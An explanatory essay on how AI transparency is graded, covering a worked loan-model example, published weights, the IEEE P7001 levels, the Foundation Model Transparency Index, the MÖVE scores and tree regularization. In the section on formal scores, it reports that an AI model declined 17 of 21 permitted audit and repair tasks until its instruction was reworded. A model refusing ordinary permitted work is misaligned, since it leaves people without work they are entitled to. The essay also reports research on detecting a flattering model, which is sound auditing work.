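# Grading the transparency of AI systems, and what simplified explanations lose

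## What would a transparency score measure?

An AI system is transparent to the extent that an outsider can find out and understand what it does and how it does it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency appeared in 73, more often than any other principle. But *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), which reviewed the ways people score AI systems, found many established measures of fairness but little research on scoring transparency, and no standard for it.

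Transparency is hard to score partly because the people who ask for it want different things. A borrower wants to know what would get a loan approved. An inspector wants the test records, and an engineer wants to find the step in the calculation that produced a bad answer. A system can meet one of these needs well and the other two not at all.

### A loan model with ten questions

An AI model is a mathematical function that calculates an output from an input. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights, which set how strongly one quantity in the calculation affects the next. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. The model's input-output behaviour is the complete list of which output goes with which input, regardless of how the model calculates the output.

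Nobody could write that list out for most models, but it is easy for a small one. Suppose a bank's model decides on loans from ten yes-or-no answers. These can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a table of 1,024 rows, each ending in "approve" or "refuse", contains every decision the model can make.

Suppose the table has this pattern. Three of the questions ask whether the applicant has a regular income, has a clean payment record and wants a loan smaller than half a year's income. The model approves anyone who meets at least two of these three conditions, except applicants who are under 25, rent their home and have moved in the past year. The other four questions make no difference. The bank's staff don't know this pattern. They have only the model, a neural network with ten inputs, sixteen intermediate units and one output, which comes to 193 parameters.

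An outsider could receive the full table, a three-question rule, or the network's 193 parameters. The table is exact, but somebody has to find any patterns in it. The rule approves a loan if at least two of income, payment record and loan size are favourable. It agrees with the network on 960 of 1,024 rows, or 93.75%. In the other 64 rows, all for young renters who have just moved, the rule approves a loan that the network refuses. The parameters reproduce every row, but no single parameter need represent "young renter who has just moved".

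### Why published weights do not settle the matter

A developer that publishes a network's weights has, in one sense, disclosed everything about its behaviour. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, notes that the weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculation) together determine what the network does on every possible input. In July 2026, for example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put all 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model online (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

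The number of weights is only part of the problem, because a weight means little apart from the other weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, reordered the internal units of two small networks and flipped the signs of the weights into and out of half of those units. Every weight changed, but the networks still computed exactly the same function.

AI systems can now do some of this reading for people. Liu and Yang tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on networks that predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. Most of the networks carried one planted relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Astra recovered the relationship from the weights alone in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights, but on networks of 3,457 weights it missed a relationship between two laboratory values in two of three attempts. With a tool for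 running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. For these small networks, running the model helped Astra, and seeing the weights added no benefit that Liu and Yang could measure.

An AI's understanding of a network from its weights can also be shallow. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra could tell which game a network plays, but mostly from the first layer of weights, which works like a map of where objects appear on the board. With a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, Astra located the nine holes but was wrong about the whacking. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5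 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly calculated that one network's training had stopped after about three updates, but it mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals.

Language models are harder still. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) cites a result from the MIT group that first reported Astra's weight reading. In four attempts, Astra never identified from the weights which 270-million-parameter model was sycophantic, or prone to flattery. It chose correctly in all three pairs once it had a tool for inspecting the models' attention, the part of the calculation that determines which earlier words affect the next one.

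Published weights are still useful. They give researchers a model's internal states and its full range of outputs, which is enough for many studies of how a model works, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). But the understanding has to come from those studies, which progress slowly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for weights whose use could be captured in one short description, and checked each description on fresh text. Even in language models trained to keep most weights at zero, which makes them easier to study, only 12 to 31% of the weights passed.

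### Four things a score can grade

A transparency score can measure how much is disclosed about a model, how simple the model is, how well people can predict what it does, or how closely an explanation matches it. A high score on one of these is only weak evidence of a high score on the others.

Disclosure is the information a developer publishes about a system, such as its data, testing and uses. The bank's published approval rates for applicants under and over 25 are one example. Auditors and safety certifiers depend on this kind of information. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE under which certifiers should at least see documents showing how the maker tested the system; higher levels may require source code and details of where the training data came from. Disclosure indexes count how many such items a company has published, but a company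 can publish many items without informing most people. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. While 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers thought that current transparency practice reflected their needs very well, only 28% of users agreed. Only 29% of users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and limits.

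A model's simplicity matters most to researchers and to firms that want to check a whole model before they rely on it, and it does not depend on what anyone publishes. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason for this choice.

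Decision trees, which people also often regard as simple, reach an answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. In a tree version of the three-question rule, the first question is about income and the second is about the payment record. If both answers support the same decision, the sequence ends there. Otherwise, the size of the loan determines the decision.

One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down under a fixed code. Suppose the code uses one bit for each row of the table and 32 bits for each parameter. For a tree, it uses one bit at each node to mark it as a question or a verdict, then four more bits to identify the question or one more to give the verdict.

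| Description of the loan model | Length in bits | Rows correct, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question tree | 37 | 960 |
| Tree that includes the exception for young renters | 100 | 1,024 |
| Full table | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Network's parameters | 6,176 | 1,024 |

The network takes far more bits than its behaviour requires, so counting parameters can badly overstate how complicated a model's behaviour is. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how the model was written down. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or computes a given function, so any shorter program must go wrong on at least one input. The loan model's function fits into a line of code of about thirty characters. If the bank had filled in the 1,024 rows by tossing a coin, there would almost certainly be no program much shorter than the table. No general procedure can find the shortest program,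 but any short program that someone finds sets an upper limit on the complexity.

Users mostly care whether they can predict what a system will do. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot, whose owner needs to know what it would do if they fell or forgot their medicine. Simulatability is the technical term for whether a person given the model or its explanation can work out the model's output. Lipton's strict definition requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The three-question tree meets this requirement. The bank's network requires 176 multiplications per applicant, which a patient person could do with a calculator, but few would consider the time reasonable.

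Lipton also noted that a large model can take little effort to use. Looking up one applicant in the 1,024-row table takes seconds, but nobody can hold the whole table in mind. For much the same reason, Lipton denied that decision trees are inherently simple, because a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

The remaining thing a score could measure is how well an explanation matches the model. An explanation describes a model in words, rules, numbers or a smaller model, to help a person understand it. "We refused you because you are under 25, rent and have just moved" explains one decision. The three-question rule explains the whole model. It can also make decisions itself, so it is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate a complex one.

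Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's actual outputs. The rule's fidelity is 93.75% if every row counts equally, but some rows are more common among applicants than others. Fidelity therefore depends on the input distribution, which is how often each possible input occurs. If one applicant in a hundred falls into the 64 rows that the rule gets wrong, fidelity is 99%. If the bank opens a branch beside a university and that share rises to one in four, fidelity drops to 75%, even though the rule and the network haven't changed. If the bank had tested the rule only on older homeowners, the students would be out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs used to build or test the explanation.

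An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. A program that looks up each applicant in the full table has perfect fidelity to the network, but it doesn't show how the network reaches an answer, because the network multiplies and adds rather than looking up rows. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The lookup program is a counterexample to that assumption. Liu and Yang use "faithful" differently, to describe a surrogate whose predictions track the network's, which is fidelity.

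An auditor checking whether the bank treats age groups fairly can learn a lot from a high-fidelity explanation, provided the fidelity holds for each group and not just on average. An accident investigator needs faithfulness, because an explanation that predicts the right outputs for the wrong reasons could lead engineers to repair a part that was working.

### What makes a score formal

A formal score has a stated object, a rule for assigning values and a scale, along with evidence that it is repeatable and measures what it is meant to measure. "The loan model is 94% transparent" has no stated object, so a reader can't tell what was measured. "The three-question rule agrees with the network on 93.75% of rows, counting each row once" has an object, a rule and a scale from 0 to 100%, and anyone with the table can repeat the count.

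Simulatability is a clear idea, but according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), no specific protocol existed for measuring it. One earlier study measured the distance between people's estimates and the model's output, while the 2020 study measured the share of multiple-choice questions people answered correctly, so their scores can't be compared directly.

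A transparency score based on how well Astra can describe a network from its weights could vary between attempts and would partly depend on the prompt. In Liu and Yang's three attempts on the same network of 3,457 weights, Astra's estimate of the planted interaction ranged from zero to 2.39 times its real strength. Astra also declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks under a one-line instruction, but none of 24 after Liu and Yang replaced that line with a fuller paragraph.

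A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. McCormack and Bendechache report that researchers often judge transparency by asking users how much they trust a system's results. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the risk with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

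The IEEE standard, which lists loan recommendation systems among the products it covers, is a serious attempt to meet these requirements. It has separate scales from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each level, an assessor decides whether a required property is demonstrably present. The levels are only a ranking, so a system at level 4 is not twice as transparent as one at level 2. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE has since ratified the standard. The worked examples that Winfield and colleagues published all concern fictional systems, so they don't show whether two assessors of the same real product would assign it the same level.

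## How are AI systems graded on what their makers disclose?

Disclosure is the easiest part of transparency to grade, because an assessor can check that a document exists without understanding the model it describes. The IEEE standard gives a product a separate transparency level for each of five audiences. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores an AI company by adding up its points on a hundred yes-or-no questions.

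### Levels for five audiences

Winfield and colleagues explain how the IEEE working group made transparency testable, even though it isn't a physical quantity, like energy consumption, that an instrument can measure. The standard defines transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that makes sense to that person. It then names concrete things an assessor can look for, such as a manual or a data recorder.

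For robots, an abbreviated version of two of the five scales looks like this:

| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
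| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3, but the levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker can offer a simulation instead of a manual. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product would already have and deliberately made the higher levels demanding. In 2021, the two question-answering functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer either question fluently, so the harder part of the test is giving a true answer.

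Winfield and colleagues demonstrate a transparency assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a Wi-Fi connection and a chatbot that runs in the cloud. An earlier study of the toy's ethical risks found that it kept no log of events, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. For the assessment, they assume that the maker has since added a recorder.

For users, RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2. Parents get a manual that covers the risks of addiction, deception and excessive trust, and explains how to guard against hackers. Parents and children also get an interactive online guide. To reach level 3, the bear would have to explain its last action when asked.

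The toy reaches only level 1 for the general public, because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It misses level 2, which requires information about where a robot's sensors are and what data it stores. This gap is significant because the toy films whoever is in the room.

The bear reaches level 2 for safety certifiers because it meets the European standard for electric toys and they can see how the maker validated it. It also reaches level 2 for accident investigators because of the new recorder, without which they would have had nothing. It reaches level 2 for lawyers and expert witnesses because they can read the ethical risk assessment. Level 3 for this last group would also require the company to have an ethical governance process.

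A system gets five separate grades and no overall score. Winfield and colleagues warn against saying only that a product complies with the standard, because it can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, as a robot vacuum cleaner with a decent manual would.

The same scales can guide the design of a product that doesn't exist yet. In the second example, a fictional company called nextVac plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. It chooses level 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and accident investigators, and level 4 for lawyers, and it has to justify not choosing higher levels. For instance, the robot needs no "why did you just do that?" function because it has only a few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. Its log can omit the reasons for decisions because the robot doesn't learn. These choices are only requirements for the engineers,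 so an assessor would later have to check that the finished robot has the log.

The standard leaves the choice of levels to a separate risk assessment, because how high they should be depends on the harm a failure could cause. IEEE approved the final version in December 2021 and published it the following March. In December 2025, the catalogue page from IEEE (2022) still listed the standard as active, with no project to revise it.

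### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator earns one point or none, and the total score is the sum of these points.

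One indicator is whether a company discloses what it cost to build its main model. IBM reported a cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported $7 million to $8 million. They were the only two of the 13 companies to earn the point.

A company can sometimes earn a point for a figure it doesn't disclose. For example, a company that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy the training used, but it can still earn the energy point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the information. If a contract forbids disclosure, clearly saying so will generally earn the point too. Wan and colleagues introduced this rule after talking to companies, so that developers would not lose points for information held by somebody else.

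A company can also earn a point without behaving well. One indicator covers how the people who produce training data are paid, where they live and what protections they have, and a company can earn the point by disclosing this even if the pay is terrible.

For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. People still had to check its findings, some of which only looked relevant.

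Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. This agreement is useful evidence that the scoring is repeatable, but both scorers belonged to the team that wrote the criteria, and someone outside the team might agree with them less often when scoring the same documents.

Each company next saw its provisional score and had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

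The score partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. A company can reveal things that no outside researcher could find, such as how it organises its staff. But the companies that declined to write reports may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released code or terms of use, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

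Many companies don't take part. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company told the researchers it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

Companies that take part often explain why they leave questions unanswered. Google argued that exact figures for its training computation could reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. These arguments are plausible for some items, but IBM earned every point in the section on data, labour and computing power, so a company can answer all of those questions and still operate.

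IBM's total score of 95 was the highest in the Index's history. It was the only company to let outside bodies such as auditors see its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the Index's researchers. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place, scoring 14 each. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

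DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published the weights of the models that the Index examined, but they averaged only 30 points. Companies across the industry disclosed especially little about training data, earning only 15% of the available points for describing its size, languages and subject matter and for giving outsiders access to it. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to demonstrate its model's abilities. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of a good test result came from the model having seen the questions before.

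### Did AI companies become more secretive?

The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Because the Index also changed, these scores alone don't show that companies disclosed more and then less.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the initial reports | Indicators | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
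| 2024 | 14 | The companies | The original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for six others | 9 unchanged, 36 derived from old ones, 55 new | 40.69 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. In 2023, the researchers could use only what companies had already published. In 2024, companies could put new information into their reports, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average. The public learned more as a result, but the rise isn't evidence that companies had become more open in their ordinary publications.

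The drop in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions became stricter. Under the old list, a company could earn a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. The new list asks which abilities the company deliberately trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

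The companies graded also changed, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall in the average score. The nine companies in both editions lost only five to six points on average. Five companies from the 2024 edition, whose scores averaged more than 60, were absent in 2025, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

Individual companies' scores changed a great deal. Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. Some of Meta's losses reflect a clear reduction in disclosure. It published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. It had also previously said that it used 16,000 chips for training, but for Llama 4 it lost the point because it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips.

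Mistral's fall has more than one cause. The Index scored Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3, whose weights the company doesn't release, in 2025. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers compiled it in 2025. Its score for data, labour and computing power fell by 15 points, to zero. The scores don't separate the effect of Mistral's new business strategy from the effect of its not writing its own report.

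Wan and colleagues address the problem of comparing editions by limiting the comparison, first to companies that appear in several editions and then to the nine unchanged indicators. They also list specific disclosures that disappeared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average. Over a longer period, however, the average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from about 36 points in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite the stricter questions.

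The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) presented its results to Brazilian readers. A new edition that kept the 2025 indicators would allow a much cleaner comparison. Wan and colleagues expect it to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

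### Scoring models instead of companies

A company's score is less useful to someone choosing a model, because the Index examines one main model per company, and the company may document its other models better or worse. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 separate models for the German public sector. The benchmark, from the Berlin company Bundesdruckerei, also tests the models' performance, energy use and political knowledge.

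Its transparency score is based on 21 questions. Twenty come from the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the last is whether the developer has signed the code. Most answers earn 0 points for no information, 1 for partial information or 2 for clear information that others can verify, so the maximum is 42. Two people scored the models independently, and an AI agent provided a further check. A team member then reviewed the 27.4% of cases where the agent disagreed with the human scores.

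The models scored between 18 and 38, with an average of 26.9. The two highest scorers were Apertus models from Swiss AI, with 38 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 32 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A single grade for the developer would have hidden this difference.

The contrast is sharper for OpenAI, which scored 35 out of 100 on the Index for o3, a model whose weights it has not released. Dalerci and colleagues gave OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, whose weights are public, 31 out of 42 points (74%). Some of this gap must come from differences in the questions, since MÖVE covers much less of what happens after release. Still, a ministry choosing GPT-OSS would learn little from o3's score.

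When one company adapts another's model, a MÖVE score doesn't show which of them deserves the credit or blame. The lowest score went to Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, which Nous Research made by further training a Mistral model. Companies that adapt models this way usually document their own changes but not the data and computation behind the original. The low score is still a fair warning to buyers that information is missing.

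*Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rating for such supply chains. It grades how visible each contribution to a system is, including the data sources and the people involved, and uses these grades to rank the whole process. For an adapted model, such a rating could separate gaps in the original developer's disclosures from gaps in those of the firm that adapted it.

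None of these scores shows whether the intended reader can follow what a company has published. In *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) used language models to try to measure this from the text. One measure covers replicability, or whether a description has enough detail for someone to rebuild the system, and the other covers whether its style suits a lay reader. The measures correlated with the opinions of users and experts.

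These two goals can conflict, because extra detail can confuse a reader. A list of all 193 parameters in the bank's loan network would let an engineer rebuild it exactly, but it wouldn't help a rejected applicant understand the decision. A checklist that awards one point for publishing the parameters doesn't reflect this difference.

### How the choice of questions changes the ranking

Counting every question equally gives topics with more questions more influence on the total score, even though it looks neutral. Suppose two makers of loan software, Alder and Birch, answer ten questions, four about training data and six about how customers use the product.

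| Maker | Training data, of 4 | Customer use, of 6 | Total, of 10 | Average of the two topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 5 | 6 | 54% |
| Birch | 4 | 1 | 5 | 58% |

Alder scores higher if every question has equal weight, and Birch scores higher if both topics have equal weight. Neither method is obviously fairer. Someone investigating whether the software learned to discriminate would care more about the data, while a bank's complaints department might care more about customer use.

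Changing the weights also changes some rankings in the real Index. Google beat Amazon by 41 points to 39 in the official total, but Amazon leads by 42% to 40% when 15 of the larger topics, for which Wan and colleagues published percentage scores, count equally. DeepSeek officially finished one point ahead of Meta but falls four percentage points behind with equal weights. The top three companies stay in the same order and the bottom three stay at the bottom, so the choice of weights matters mainly in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close.

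A single question can also reverse a comparison. In MÖVE, models from developers that signed the EU code averaged 27.6 points, and the others averaged 26.3. But two of the signatories' points come from a question about whether the developer signed the code. Without that question, the signatories average 25.6, which is lower than the others. Dalerci and colleagues note that the signatories disclose less about training data and computation, which is more informative than the difference in totals.

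The IEEE standard avoids the weighting problem by keeping its five grades separate, but this means it can't rank products. The Index's researchers publish a total along with the company reports and the underlying data, so readers can apply their own weights. That is reasonable for specialists, but most people will see only the totals, such as IBM's 95 and xAI's 14.

Reweighting can't account for information that no question covers. Anthropic scored 46 points to OpenAI's 35 in the 2025 Index, and OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not. But Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published significantly more about its models' effects on users' mental health, which the Index did not cover. Adding questions fills such gaps but makes the years harder to compare. The original list, for instance, had no indicators for synthetic training data or for the protocols that let AI agents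 work together.

The most serious omission is that none of the Index's 100 questions asks whether anyone can explain why a model gave a particular answer. The closest one awards a point if users can see the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. IBM could publish all its data, costs and test results, and earn its 95 points, without anyone knowing how its neural network turns a question into a reply. RoboTED likewise earned all its grades without anyone having to understand how its chatbot chooses what to say to a child.

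Winfield and colleagues saw this difficulty. They ask, without answering, whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still can't understand its behaviour, as may be true of a neural network. They argue that assessing systems that learn is still worthwhile, especially if the assessment exposes what is missing. The IEEE scales can do this to some extent, because their higher levels require the reasons behind a robot's decisions. Wan and colleagues defend their Index more simply, by saying that it measures companies' practices. That defence works as long as readers treat the score as a grade for disclosure, since an engineer who has to find out why a model failed needs a different kind of test.

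## Can a model be graded by how simple it is?

Simplicity is a property of the model itself, so a company can't raise this grade by publishing more documents. But it is hard to decide what to measure. The number of parameters is a poor choice, because a network can have far more of them than its behaviour requires, as the bank's does. Researchers have instead counted the questions in a decision tree that imitates the model, measured how the model's inputs combine, or measured how much computation it takes to explain its decisions.

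### Running a model on blank paper

Under Lipton's strict definition, a model is simulatable only if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this excludes some methods people understand well. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations and favouring the moves that win more often. People can learn the procedure but cannot play out enough games by hand to match a strong program.

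The post therefore distinguishes decision simulatability from theory simulatability. A model has decision simulatability if a person can step through its procedure and reach the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours and then operate it without the material, using only a pen and blank paper, however long that takes.

Tree search has theory simulatability because a person has little to remember. Working out one move by hand might take years, but they would always know what to write next. An unexplained network doesn't have it, because nobody can memorise a large list of weights, and without the list a person could run the network only if they had worked out what it does. A tree search that used a trained network to judge positions would fail at that step for the same reason.

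In the bank's case, nobody could reproduce the 1,024-row table from memory, but someone who has found its pattern could decide any application without looking at the table.

The post also claimed that a model simple enough for a person to simulate could perform no better than a person. A commenter pointed out that training might produce a very simple rule that nobody had thought of. People could then apply the rule by hand, even though they had never performed as well without it.

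### Training a network to resemble a short tree

If simplicity can be scored, a developer can train a model to improve that score. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) did this in *Beyond Sparsity* with tree regularization, a method the forum post discusses at length.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures a network's errors on its examples. Regularization adds a penalty to the loss, so that training also avoids some unwanted property. The usual penalties, known as L1 and L2, discourage large weights. Tree regularization discourages networks that only a long series of questions could imitate, and it calculates the penalty as follows:

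1. Run the current network on a reference set of training examples and record its yes-or-no answers.
2. Fit a decision tree to those answers, with at least five examples at each endpoint, and prune it using separate data.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each example and take the average. This is the average path length.
4. Multiply the average by a chosen strength and add it to the loss.

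The bank's model shows how to calculate the average number of questions. Suppose a tree applies the three-question rule and, if the rule favours approval, checks for the exception. The check's first question is whether the applicant is under 25. Of the rows that reach the check, half need only that question, a quarter also need the question about renting, and the last quarter need those two and the question about moving. The check therefore averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 questions. The three-question rule averages 2.5, because half the rows are settled after two questions. Since only half the rows reach the exception check, the whole tree averages 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 3.375.

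Wu and colleagues chose this average over the total number of questions in the tree because a few unusual cases can make a tree large even if most paths through it are short. The bank's exact tree has 14 question nodes and the three-question rule has five, but the average applicant answers less than one extra question with the exact tree.

The fourth step has a technical obstacle. Training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. But a fitted tree usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, then suddenly gains or loses a branch, so there is no slope for training to use.

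The solution was a second neural network, which takes all of the first network's weights as its input and estimates the average path length. The researchers trained it on 50 to 100 sets of weights for which they had fitted an actual decision tree and counted the questions. Some of these sets came from the current training run and others were random. The researchers retrained the estimator as they went, dropping old examples because the first network's weights had since changed. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use it in place of the true count.

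### What tree regularization achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 patients with HIV, and recordings of 630 English speakers. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Tree regularization helped when the imitating trees were short. On the sepsis task, with average path lengths of 2 to 10, tree-regularized networks scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with the usual penalties. They also outscored decision trees trained directly on the data.

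The researchers wrote the rule that generated the labels for an artificial task, so they knew the right answer. With a strong penalty, the imitating tree contained three questions, all consistent with that rule. Seven of ten training runs from different random starting points produced trees with the same structure. These results are better evidence than a tree that merely looks sensible, although the rule was simple and suited a tree.

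The researchers showed the sepsis trees to a specialist. He thought the tree for mechanical ventilation was sensible because all its questions concerned breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, since it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. These odd predictions prompted useful hypotheses about what the data had left out.

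But the odd tree may not have described the network well. Wu and colleagues reported fidelity for 12 prediction tasks, using somewhat smaller networks for the medical tasks. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 93% and was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital. They called the trees' predictions "faithful", but measured only fidelity.

Training time is a weak objection to the method. On the speech data, a pass through the examples took 2,191 seconds on average, less than 4% more than the 2,116 seconds with an ordinary penalty. The forum post called training time a crucial flaw because it nearly doubled, to 3,977 seconds, but that figure is for a pass that includes retraining the estimator, which the researchers did only once every 25 passes.

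A more serious problem is that one short tree may not suit every input. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* warns that requiring a single tree can produce a model that is neither easy to interpret nor accurate. It proposes a separate tree for each of several regions that people define in advance. Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, applied the same idea to patients in critical care and patients with HIV. Each tree can then stay short, but understanding the whole model requires learning more trees.

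### Large trees, training recipes and running time

Commenters on the forum post asked why anyone would keep the network if a readable tree could imitate it. The post's author hoped to combine a network's performance with an explanation people could understand, and conceded that tree regularization doesn't fully achieve this. Better training can't remove one difficulty. If a network makes fewer errors than its own tree, the whole advantage comes from cases where the two disagree, and the tree doesn't explain those cases. One commenter asked what to do if something went wrong in one of them, and the author had no good answer.

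Another objection was that decision trees aren't necessarily readable. Someone who had studied a large tree for hours couldn't work through it on blank paper either, because they wouldn't remember all its questions. The author replied that this is why the method penalises long paths. The commenter answered that a task as complex as recognising images would produce only large trees, whatever the penalty. Trees are therefore simple only when they are small, as Lipton had argued.

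One objection to the blank-paper test is that someone could memorise the recipe for training a network instead of its weights. Even the random starting weights come from a generator that follows a rule, so a person with unlimited time and paper could rebuild the identical network and run it. By that reasoning, every network would have theory simulatability.

The author replied that the person would also have to memorise all the training data and labels. More importantly, knowing the recipe makes the training process transparent, but a person could follow every step and still not know how the finished model makes decisions. In the bank's case, a clerk who had retrained the network by hand would still have the same 193 unexplained numbers.

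Another commenter suspected that theory simulatability was really about compression, meaning whether the model has a short description. Kolmogorov complexity measures that, but it ignores how long the shortest program takes to run and how hard it is to find. The commenter proposed Kt complexity, which adds a charge for time:

Kt = the smallest value, over all programs p that produce the data, of length(p) + log(t)

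Here t is the program's running time, and the logarithm is base 2 if length is measured in bits. For instance, a 240-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 240 + 10 = 250. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the score.

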